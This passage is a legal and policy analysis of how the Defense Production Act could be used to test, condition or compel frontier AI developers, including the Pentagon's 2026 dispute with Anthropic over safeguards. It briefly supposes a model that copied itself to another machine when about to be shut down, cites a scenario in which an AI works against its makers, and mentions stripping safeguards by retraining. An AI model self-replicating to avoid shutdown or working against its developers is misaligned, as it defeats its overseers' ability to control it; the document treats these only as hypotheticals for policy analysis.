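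President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce later abandoned the rule. Section 705 did not change, so while the Act is in force a president can send out a new survey without asking Congress. Trump has so far preferred cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his Executive Order 14409 of 2026 aims to expand voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models but does not impose formal licensing or a duty to get clearance.

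### Whether section 705 covers questions about safety

Biden's order invoked the Act without naming a section. The Institute for Law & AI infers from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that the main basis was section 705, now 50 U.S.C. 4555. That section lets the president demand reports and records, inspect "premises or property" and take sworn testimony to obtain information necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. The power expressly includes studies of American industry's capacity to support the national defense.

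Some Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists questioned whether this was enough. They argued that the Act is about production and that Biden was using it to restrict AI developers. By their reasoning, the government may ask a company how many engines it can build, but may not use that question to supervise how the company designs them.

Past practice supports the critics. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, whereas Biden's order demanded reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. Commerce's previous survey of the AI industry dates from 1994. A survey that Commerce and the Pentagon announced in November 2026, which Newsroom America lists among news about the Act, is more typical. It asks about 500 manufacturing organizations what is holding back 3D printing for defense. Even ordinary surveys have had critics. In 1992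 President George H. W. Bush said that collecting this kind of data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of their owners and workers.

Commerce defended its questions by tying each one to military supply. It argued in the September 2024 notice that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, and that dual-use foundation models would make these products more capable. It said officials therefore needed to know how many companies could make such models, whether the models might cause accidents, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It said it asked about biological weapons and self-replication because the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used these models.

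The institute's author finds the critics' published legal arguments dubious. Shaw and colleagues read section 705 more broadly than Biden did. Because the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, they think the power covers any AI application that seriously threatens basic services, the economy or public health. They see nothing in the statute to stop Commerce from making a single demand for a wide range of information outside any regular schedule, or from asking about models already on sale, though a news report had suggested it would ask only about future ones.

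No court seems to have ruled on this issue before Trump revoked the order. Commerce's argument is convincing for a question such as whether an attacker could hijack a model the Air Force uses. It would be weak for a question such as whether a chatbot gives teenagers harmful dieting advice, because the answer would not help anyone administer the Act. A war with China would give officials a defense reason to ask many more questions, but not every question that civilian AI safety rules cover.

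Officials might also try to use section 705 to run their own tests on a model, as well as to send questionnaires. If a copy of the model's weights counts as "property", they could argue that inspecting it includes testing it. A developer would reply that Congress meant physical inspections, such as those of a warehouse. Whichever way a court ruled, section 705 would only give the government information. A company that truthfully reported a dangerous model would have complied with the section and could still release the model.

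### Safety conditions on scarce chips

The government would need to attach conditions to a Title I allocation order to make a developer act on a bad test result. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Commerce could allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order companies that did not to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous frontier models.

The institute called this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and thought it unlikely, because recent presidents had been reluctant to use allocation at all. It also noted that during the Covid-19 pandemic officials used priority orders to increase production, never to restrict it. Commerce's scrap-metal order of August 2026 shows less reluctance, but it controls where sellers send their goods, not the safety of those goods.

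A war over Taiwan would create the shortage that allocation requires. With few new accelerators arriving, Commerce could set conditions for receiving a share of the next quarter's supply. A developer might have to protect its weights against Chinese theft, let federal staff test each new model, and wait for the results before releasing it. Commerce could easily justify the requirement to protect weights as national defense. For the testing requirements, it could cite guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee under which officials may use Title I to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. The institute notes that some researchers expect AI to create risks of all four kinds.

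The effect on a developer would depend on how many accelerators it already had. Suppose the developer in the earlier case plans a training run that would occupy its 60,000 training accelerators for 20 weeks. With an allotment of 40,000 more, it could finish in 12 weeks, if the time falls in proportion to the number of accelerators. If it rejects the conditions and loses the allotment, it finishes eight weeks later, and federal staff never test the model. A start-up with no accelerators of its own could not train the model at all without an allotment. This kind of condition would therefore put the most pressure on the companies with the fewest accelerators, which are probably not the ones a president would be worried about.

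Commerce would have to issue a directive to control machines that a company already owns. The directive might forbid training runs above a certain size until the developer had passed specified tests. That looks much more like regulating a product than rationing a material, and the developer would argue that the shortage was a pretext. The government could best answer that it was still rationing, because it had decided not to devote scarce computing capacity to a model that might prove too dangerous to use.

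### Agreements among rivals

Some developers might want to share test results or slow down together, but competitors who agree to delay a product risk an antitrust case. The institute believes fear of such a case has held back cooperation on safety. It suggests that a voluntary agreement under section 708 could cover joint safety research, common standards and sharing information about dangerous abilities. The agreement could even cover a pause, or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs.

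President Trump's use of section 708 for munitions makers shows how such an agreement starts. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), he delegated the power to arrange voluntary agreements to the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Defense Secretary. Before there is an agreement, officials and companies still have to meet and negotiate terms, and the Attorney General must then approve them. No munitions agreement seems to have appeared by early December.

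In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026), Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the industrial base, says the aim is to let rivals discuss supply problems and "essentially collude". Ten to twelve companies now want to produce solid rocket motors, and he wants to bring all the makers into one room and ask how he should approach the market. They might also discuss staffing, materials and certification. Cadenazzi pushed for this for nine months before the president's memo became public, so section 708 is not always quick.

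AI developers could start with a similar meeting. One company might warn the others that a new attack gets past its safeguards, or they might all agree to run the same test for self-replication. The Attorney General should readily approve such cooperation, since it barely restricts competition. The companies could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but only for joint research. According to Mondaq, that law gives them weaker protection than section 708 but does not require government supervision.

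A pause would be much harder to approve because it would reduce AI developers' output, whereas the munitions makers are meeting to increase theirs. The Attorney General would have to find that slowing American AI during a war with China was necessary for a defense objective, and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. The Attorney General could conceivably find this if the government believed the models endangered the United States itself, but officials would know that the agreement did not bind Chinese developers.

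Official approval may still not be the main obstacle. According to Mondaq, there are no known reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because officials settle their differences while drafting it. The Energy Department has already arranged an agreement for nuclear-fuel companies, which are now allowed to coordinate on everything from mining to reprocessing.

The more serious weakness is that companies can refuse to join. If four of the five leading developers agreed to limit their training runs for six months, the fifth could carry on and overtake them, so the four might not sign. The government could respond by allocating new chips only to companies that kept to the limit, but the agreement would then be barely voluntary. Allocating chips also depends on Title I, which, unlike section 708, would expire if Congress let the Act lapse.

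### Paying for security and testing

The government could also pay for some safety measures with Title III money. The institute suggests attaching conditions to these contracts that would help the government track or license AI. A president might fund data centers that are better protected against theft, or independent laboratories for testing models, if he was willing to find them essential to the national defense. Recent practice suggests that he could make this finding quickly. Trump waived some of Title III's requirements in February 2026, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303* (2026). He did so again in his October determination on oil, according to the law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

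Title III can impose conditions only on companies that want its money. In spring 2020 the Pentagon used it to award $133 million for masks and $138 million for vaccine supplies. Awards of this size could pay for a well-equipped testing laboratory, but a frontier developer could do without them and so avoid the conditions.

Someone would also have to run the tests. Section 703 of the Act lets agencies hire specialists outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. The volunteer reserve of industry executives could in theory supply more people, but the institute reported in 2024 that the reserve had no active units and that many considered it a failure. A president who wanted federal staff to test every new model in the first month of a war would need to have recruited them beforehand.

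### What could delay or stop a dangerous model

Suppose that, three months into a war, a developer finds that its finished model copied itself to another machine when it was about to be shut down. The company thinks it has fixed the fault and plans to release the model in ten days, but officials disagree.

| Tool | What officials could do | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Demand the test records and question staff under oath | None, because it only collects information |
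| Title III contract | Enforce safety terms that the developer accepted with earlier funding | Delay, if the terms cover release |
| Voluntary agreement | Ask the developer to keep to a joint testing standard | Delay, if it has joined and keeps its word |
| Condition on new chips | Refuse the next allotment | None for this model, but possible delay for the next |
| Priority order | Claim the computing capacity that would serve customers | Delay, or a smaller release |
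| Allocation directive | Forbid the developer to run the model on its accelerators for customers | Could stop it while the directive lasts |

Ten days is very little time for any of them. A developer normally has at least 10 working days just to accept or reject a rated order, and the scrap-metal order took effect four weeks after the president's finding. Officials could move faster in an emergency, particularly if they had already drafted the directive, which Shaw and colleagues' emergency planning proposal would encourage. A directive would also need a legal link to the shortage of computing capacity. If the developer had plenty of spare accelerators, officials would find it hard to present the order as an allocation.

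Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a much bolder use of the Act in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop rather than an analysis of what the law permits. In one of its two endings, American leaders have evidence that the leading company's AI is working against its makers, and they want time to build a safer one without losing the US lead over China. The president uses the Act to shut down the most advanced projects of the leading company's American rivals and give it most of their computing capacity.

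Title I might support some of this plan. A directive could halt the rivals' training runs, and a set-aside could reserve their machines for defense work. But the Act no longer lets the government requisition companies' machines. The rivals could also cite Commerce's rule that an allocation must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. And the plan would give the developer whose AI had caused the alarm control of much of the country's computing capacity, so the public would be safer only if the order set strict conditions on how that developer used that capacity.

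## The view that the Act suits neither purpose and Congress should write the rules

Under the Act, a president and a few officials could decide whether to order a developer to skip safety tests or to run more of them. Some people think this is the wrong way to decide such a question, even in wartime, and want Congress to decide it by statute. They include a law professor, two Democratic senators and several free-market groups, who would disagree about what the statute should contain.

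### Different reasons for turning to Congress

Rozenshtein, the law professor, argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. The Act is poorly suited to this because it covers how officials can get something made or delivered, but has no standard for how reliable a model must be before it helps choose targets. An official who used the Act to impose such a standard would have to invent it, and the next president could withdraw it in a day, as President Trump did with the reporting duties Biden had imposed.

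Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim want to preserve the Act as a strong law for dealing with shortages, and they fear that using it to coerce companies will end its support in both parties. That support has survived earlier disputes. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress opposed Biden's spending on clean energy under the Act, while others complained that Trump was too slow to use it against Covid-19. The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic did not visibly end that support either, since a House committee voted unanimously for a five-year renewal about seven weeks later. But the Pentagon had only made a threat. If a president actually forced a company to do something that half of Congress opposed, he might struggle to find a majority to renew the Act the next time it expired. Both senators sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles renewals and which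 Democrats will control from January.

Writers at the Cato Institute, the National Taxpayers Union and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, object to open-ended presidential control of industry, whatever its aim, and cite the 2023 reporting duties as an example. Grabow, at Cato, complains of "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". This objection is weaker in wartime, because a Pentagon order for computing capacity during a war over Taiwan would fit even a narrow definition.

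If the Act expired, the free-market groups might see little loss, but the senators would lose a law they want to keep strong. Congress would still have to write rules for military AI.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for reforming the Act is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. Ohio Republican Warren Davidson introduced it on 25 February with two other Republicans and two Democrats. It would extend the Act's expiring parts to 30 September 2031. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) contains several other changes that could affect an AI developer:

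| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a Title I order | The president deems it "necessary or appropriate" | He must deem it necessary |
| Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market | Two findings, on scarcity and need | The same findings, plus a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency |
| Duration of that control | No fixed limit | One year, plus up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that national defense requires it |
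| Demands for information | Whatever is "necessary or appropriate" | Only what is necessary, and no sensitive personal information |
| Maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Challenges to government action under the Act | Usually start in a federal district court | Only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Title III's requirements in an emergency | The president can waive them | No general emergency waiver |

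The bill attaches its emergency condition to section 101(b), which covers only control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes the condition as a requirement for using any part of Title I, but under the bill's text the Pentagon could still place an ordinary priority order for a model, or for a block of computing capacity, without a declared emergency.

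The bill would also move several functions from the president to his subordinates. The president must now make the findings for Title III purchases himself; under the bill, a member of the Defense Production Act Committee would make them. The Treasury Secretary would replace the Defense Secretary as manager of the fund that pays for those purchases. The director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, would become the committee's executive director and oversee how agencies carry out the Act. The president can fire all these officials at will, so he could keep as much control as he wanted. Coordination might improve, but a company that feared the president's motives would gain little.

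The bill would give free-market critics some of what they want. It would bar the government from using Title III to acquire shares that brought its total holding in a company to 15 percent or more, which would rule out buying control of a developer this way. But it would also let the fund carry over $2 billion in uncommitted money, up from $750 million, and would require only a written notice, instead of an act of Congress, for large Title III purchases.

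The bill offers almost nothing to people who want rules on military AI. It mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of fields that a new subcommittee on emerging technology should consider studying. The subcommittee would analyze how such technologies affect national defense and how they could make agencies and industries more efficient. The bill does not require anyone to test a model, and it does not settle whether an order can require a developer to change one.

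One clause of the bill could weaken safety rules by letting the heads of agencies with Title I authority "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. The bill takes its definition of "critical technologies" from the Act's section on foreign investment, and that definition relies largely on export controls. Advanced accelerators would probably qualify, and a model might if the government controlled its export. The bill does not specify which regulations are "relevant", so if a federal agency had issued testing rules for frontier models, officials might claim that they could suspend those rules for a Pentagon purchase. The clause covers only regulations, so they could not claim the same power over a duty that Congress had written into a statute.

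Another clause would give developers a little protection. Software bought with money appropriated under the Act would have to be a standard commercial product, unless no such product met the requirements or was practical to buy. A developer could cite the clause if officials wanted a special version of its model without the usual safeguards. But it would not cover a rated order that the Pentagon paid for from its ordinary budget, which is the more likely case.

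### How much the bill would restrain a president at war

A war with China would easily meet the bill's emergency condition, since the president can declare an emergency himself. He might not need a new declaration, because the bill requires only that he use the powers to address "a national emergency declared by the President", and an existing declaration, such as the one on foreign hacking, might be close enough. Removing the words "or appropriate" would also do little to limit him, because he would still decide what was necessary, and few judges would rule during a war that an order for computing capacity was unnecessary.

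The condition would be a greater obstacle in peacetime. Suppose the president wanted Commerce to ration accelerators and supply them only to developers that passed safety tests. He now needs to make only the two findings on scarcity and need. Under H.R. 7688 he would also have to declare an emergency or show that the rationing addressed an existing one. Many presidents would hesitate to do that over a danger that had not yet materialized. The bill would therefore do more to stop a cautious president from imposing safety conditions before a war than to stop a wartime president from overriding them.

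The time limit is the part most likely to matter in a long war. Commerce's one-year scrap-metal order would fit within it. But if a war lasted 37 months, as the Korean War did, rationing that began on the first day would have to end after about 18 months unless Congress changed the law. A president might try to start again with a new order on slightly different terms, which the text does not clearly forbid. The limit also applies only to a "material", so the government could again argue that it does not cover cloud computing.

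The narrower power to demand information would also affect peacetime more than wartime. A developer could argue that asking whether its model can copy itself may be appropriate to administering the Act but is not necessary. Officials could answer that argument better if China were already using such models in a war. The ban on collecting sensitive personal information would apply in both peace and war. It could stop officials from using the Act to demand the names of users who had asked a model for help with a weapon, though they might get the names under another law.

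### Where the proposals stood on 3 December 2026

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 to 0 on 15 April. In mid-August the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

Supporters also tried to use the annual defense authorization bill. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), proposed in June, would add Davidson's DPA Modernization Act to the House version. A filed amendment can reach a vote only if the House Rules Committee allows it.

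The House passed its defense bill in July. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate version, but its supporters failed to win the vote to start debate on the Senate floor. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) therefore predicts informal negotiations to reconcile the two versions, with AI among the likely points of dispute. Those negotiations would follow a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which Field (2026) describes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) still listed the defense bill as unfinished on 3 December.

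Congress has passed a defense bill 65 years in a row, so leaders have a strong incentive to finish this one. But H.R. 7688 expires unless it becomes law, by itself or as part of another bill, before the new Congress opens on 3 January. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it and win another committee vote, and the new majority may want changes. Akin suggests that Democrats could use the spending bills to impose limits on the current budget director, Russ Vought. Democrats may also be reluctant to give his office a larger role in the Act.

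Congress could extend the Act through another stopgap funding law, which CBS News describes as apparently inevitable. That would keep the current powers in place without settling how officials may use them on AI.

### Whether Congress could act in time

The main objection to this view is that Congress would act too slowly in a war. Its recent record supports the objection. It let the Act lapse for 43 days in 2025, and H.R. 7688 had not become law nine months after its introduction.

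Congress moves faster in a crisis, but could still be too slow to regulate AI developers. It took a few months in 1950, while a developer can train a large model in a month and release it soon after. Legislators voting in the opening weeks of a war would also be thinking mainly about winning it, and would be more likely to give the president new powers than to limit them.

People who want legislation can reply that Congress should pass the rules before a war. It has long written standby powers and could write standby limits the same way. A federal statute would also be harder to override than the state safety laws that an order might preempt, provided Congress specified that section 707 does not protect a company that skips a required test.

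This reply answers the point about speed, but rules written in advance can become outdated as the technology changes. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold like the one in Biden's order covers more and more models, including some that are no longer close to the most capable. Congress could let an agency update the threshold while keeping the duty in the statute. It would then have to stop the agency from using this power to exempt a favoured developer, or to raise the threshold so far in a war that no model met it.

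Congress also might not agree on such rules in peacetime, since it has recently struggled even to renew the Act. The people who want Congress to write the rules do not share a plan, and the free-market groups might oppose new testing requirements as firmly as they oppose the Act.

### What the rules would need to say

A general instruction to use AI safely would leave officials almost as free as they are now. To matter in a war, a statute would need to address specific conflicts between orders and safety duties.

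A new law would need to state which models developers must test, for which dangers, and what happens if a model fails. It would also need a testing timetable that still works when the military sets a deadline. In the earlier example, the Pentagon ordered a model on 1 April for delivery on 1 May, and the order overrode a 90-day audit rule. Congress could instead require 20 days of tests for the most serious dangers before delivery and allow the other 70 days of the audit afterward. The first tests would end on 21 April, ten days before the deadline, so the developer could not claim that the law prevented it from delivering. The shorter timetable should apply only to the military's version, not to a public release.

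Tests also need machines and people. The statute could require every allocation order to leave a developer enough computing capacity for testing, such as the 5,000 accelerators in the hypothetical case. H.R. 7688 would help with staff by reviving the volunteer executive reserve, with units at Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security. Officials could recruit AI specialists to the reserve before a war.

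Congress would have to decide which conditions officials must put in an order and which they may not. It could require every order for a frontier model to include protection of the weights against theft, and prohibit any instruction to hide a serious incident from federal regulators. It would also have to decide what happens to state safety laws. One compromise would let the president suspend a state rule for 60 days if he named the rule and explained in writing why the developer could not obey it and deliver on time. This would prevent a developer from using a vague order as an excuse to drop every state duty it disliked.

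Congress and the courts would need to review orders much faster than H.R. 7688 provides for. Under the bill, agencies would list their priority ratings and allocations in annual reports, so Congress might learn of an order a year after officials issued it. The reports would go through the Defense Production Act Committee to the two banking committees. A wartime law could require officials to send each order within days to those committees and to the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, in classified form if necessary. It could also set a deadline for court decisions, since H.R. 7688 names the court that would hear challenges but does not require it to rule quickly.

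Congress would also want to hear from the developers, but that has become harder. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, according to AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026). Companies that disobey could lose their contracts. A developer that supplied the Pentagon under a rated order would be a contractor too. Congress could give developers a legal right to send it any order they received, along with their objections. The president might still claim executive privilege over related White House discussions, and such disputes can take a long time to resolve.

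Congress could know about an order and still be unable to stop it. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision, Congress cannot let one chamber veto an order, and the president could veto any bill that cancelled it. Congress could instead make each order expire after 60 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it. Opponents would then not need the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto. But Congress might fail to vote in time, as it did with the Act itself in 2025, and the armed forces could lose computing capacity they were using.

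## Could an order force a developer to change its safeguards?

Neither the Act nor H.R. 7688 settles whether an order can make a developer change its model. The question became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The answer depends largely on the difference between safeguards and usage terms. Safeguards are limits the developer places on what a model will do, through training or surrounding software. Usage terms are contract terms that bar a customer from certain uses without changing the model.

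### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Monitoring software on the commercial version detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov's only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The Pentagon's usage terms were also looser than those for commercial customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

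The Pentagon accepted those two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI. Rozenshtein notes that the memorandum gave officials 180 days to comply.

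Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to AP, the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei denied that it had.

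On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The threat to use the Act sounds like a demand for a different contract, but in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a senior defense official says the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt the model itself, without any safeguards. The Pentagon never made clear in public whether it meant to change the contract or the model.

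Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The same day the Pentagon's spokesman repeated the deadline but mentioned only the supply-chain label, and AP took this as a sign that officials were backing away from the Act. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

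The government appears never to have issued Anthropic an order under the Act. The three actions that Anthropic challenged in California (Trump's instruction, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation) all rested on other claims of authority. Courts have therefore ruled on the designation but not on the earlier threat to use the Act.

### What the courts decided about the label

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had misused a procurement law about sabotage by adversaries. The threat to use the Act counted against the government, because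 officials had treated Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger to national security. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a hostile motive and found it enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

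The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

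The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently, which would matter for an order under the Act. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic also cannot update Claude like ordinary software, and has to train a new model and replace the old one. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that Anthropic trains the model and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thought the company could in theory push updates.

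### Four demands an order could make

The government's legal position depends on what it asks for.

| Demand | What the developer would have to do | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Faster access to the same model | Serve the government before other customers | Strong |
| The same model without usage terms | Accept a contract that allows every lawful use | Arguable either way |
| A model retrained without safeguards | Train and deliver a new model | Weak, unless courts read the Act very broadly |
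| A model with safeguards added | Add a software filter, or train a new model | Better for the government's own copy than for the public's |

The government ordinarily uses a priority order to get a product faster, and few lawyers would dispute that use. Faster access would not have helped the Pentagon in February, because it already had Claude and was complaining about the terms. Anthropic could also have filled such an order on its regular terms and kept its two limits, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

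For the other demands, Rozenshtein asks whether the Act can compel a company to supply something it does not make, and whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one.

### Whether the Act covers products a company does not make

Title I lets the president require any person he finds "capable" of performing a contract to accept it. Federal emergency officials think this covers contracts for things a company does not ordinarily make, but Baker thinks the text does not cover them.

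Two other laws support Baker. Section 4882 of Title 10 and section 18 of the Selective Service Act both expressly reach companies that could make a product but do not yet do so. Congress therefore knew how to write this power but did not use similar words in Title I. The government would reply that "capable" is enough, since a company can be capable of making something it has never made.

The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, which fits Baker's reading. But Commerce can override the rejection, so its officials evidently think the Act sometimes lets them force a supplier to accept such an order. A court could disagree, because a department cannot give itself a power that Congress did not grant.

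Past practice partly supports the government. In 2020, the health department ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, which had never sold one. However, the carmaker was already preparing to make ventilators with a medical-device company, so it had little reason to fight the order. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service.

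Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a vast power. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend under that doctrine the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a broader view of the president's power in its opinion on the Sable pipeline, claiming that the president can allocate the effort of production itself. If courts accepted that claim, what a developer normally sells would hardly limit what the president could order.

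Baker has the better textual argument about priority orders. In a war, section 4882 lets the government require a company to supply a product it has never made, so it is harder to argue that Title I must contain the same power.

### Whether a model without usage terms is a new product

The government would argue that Claude without usage terms is the same product, because its weights and abilities are the same and only the customer's contract differs. The evidence in the California case supports this argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's usage terms were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. An order removing the terms would not require any change to the code.

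Anthropic would argue that the terms are part of the service it sells, and that it offers Claude to nobody without them. It could add that they mark the limits of what the product can safely do, much as a crane maker specifies a maximum load. Amodei made a similar point to the Pentagon in January, saying that his proposed limits came from understanding how these models fail. But the comparison also helps the government, because an owner who ignores the load limit is still using the same crane, but has taken on a risk the maker warned against.

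A developer may have a better argument under the rule that lets it keep its regular terms. Anthropic had included the two limits in its Pentagon terms from the start. The government could answer that these were not Anthropic's regular terms, since they were looser than its terms for businesses and Anthropic had offered to loosen them further. The government could also ask the Commerce Department to override the refusal.

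The government could instead issue an allocation order, to which the grounds for refusal do not apply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on the conditions of such orders arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

The allocation argument has a weakness: allocation is meant for shortages. The Pentagon's disagreement with Claude's supplier in February did not involve a shortage. A war over Taiwan could create a shortage of accelerators, but officials would still have to explain how removing a developer's ban on autonomous weapons would help allocate them.

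In the Axios report, a defense consultant suggests Anthropic could also argue that Claude is custom software for sensitive government uses, not a commercial product whose production the Act can speed up. This argument looks weaker, because Title I is not limited to goods the public can buy.

Even if the Pentagon won, the model might not do what it wanted, because removing usage terms does not remove refusals that come from training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its own partners to make the model usable for that work. A commander allowed to use Claude to choose targets might also find that it refused, and would then need a different model.

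### Retraining, and the comparison with Apple

A retrained model is much easier to describe as a new product. Judge Lin's account of how Anthropic replaces its models supports that description, because the company would have to train a model that did not exist when it received the order.

The Act defines services to include the development of critical technology items, so the government could argue that it was ordering training, a service the developer regularly performs. Officials could also point to Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse fewer requests than the commercial version. That makes it hard for the company to claim that it never supplies models with weaker safeguards.

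Much would therefore depend on how specifically a judge described the item. Anthropic would lose its best ground for refusing if the judge called the item "a model adapted for the armed forces", which it supplies, but would keep that ground if the judge called it "a model trained to select and attack targets without a human", which it does not supply.

Rozenshtein says the closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, including by writing custom software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests, concluding that the government was asking him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI dropped its best-known case, in California, after it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court settled the question.

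The government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer than it had against Apple, particularly during a war. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' authority and does not itself authorize anyone to compel production. The Defense Production Act does authorize compulsion in some form. A priority order is also a purchase at the developer's normal price, whereas Apple had nothing to sell the FBI.

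The judge's reluctance to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product is what applies here. A court could share that reluctance and still uphold the order, but it would probably look harder for clear words in the statute.

The Pentagon would also have practical reasons to hesitate before issuing such an order. It persuaded the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks, and officials would have more cause to suspect a model that Anthropic had been forced to retrain. The Act could not stop the engineers who understood the model best from resigning.

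Officials might prefer to order a copy of the weights and pay another contractor to retrain the model. Researchers have often removed safeguards from openly released models through further training, so this could be quick if the contractor had enough expertise and computing capacity. If the developer had never sold its weights with permission to alter them, it could still object that this would also be a new product, but it would not have to do any of the training itself.

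### Whether training a model is speech

A developer could also argue that an order to retrain its model would violate the First Amendment. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organization, and several other groups argued to Judge Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Lin based her ruling on Anthropic's public statements about its limits, so the ruling only indirectly supports a claim about training.

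*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) develops the claim. Özden, then a law student at Cornell, relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Court reasoned that the websites would express a message the designer rejected.

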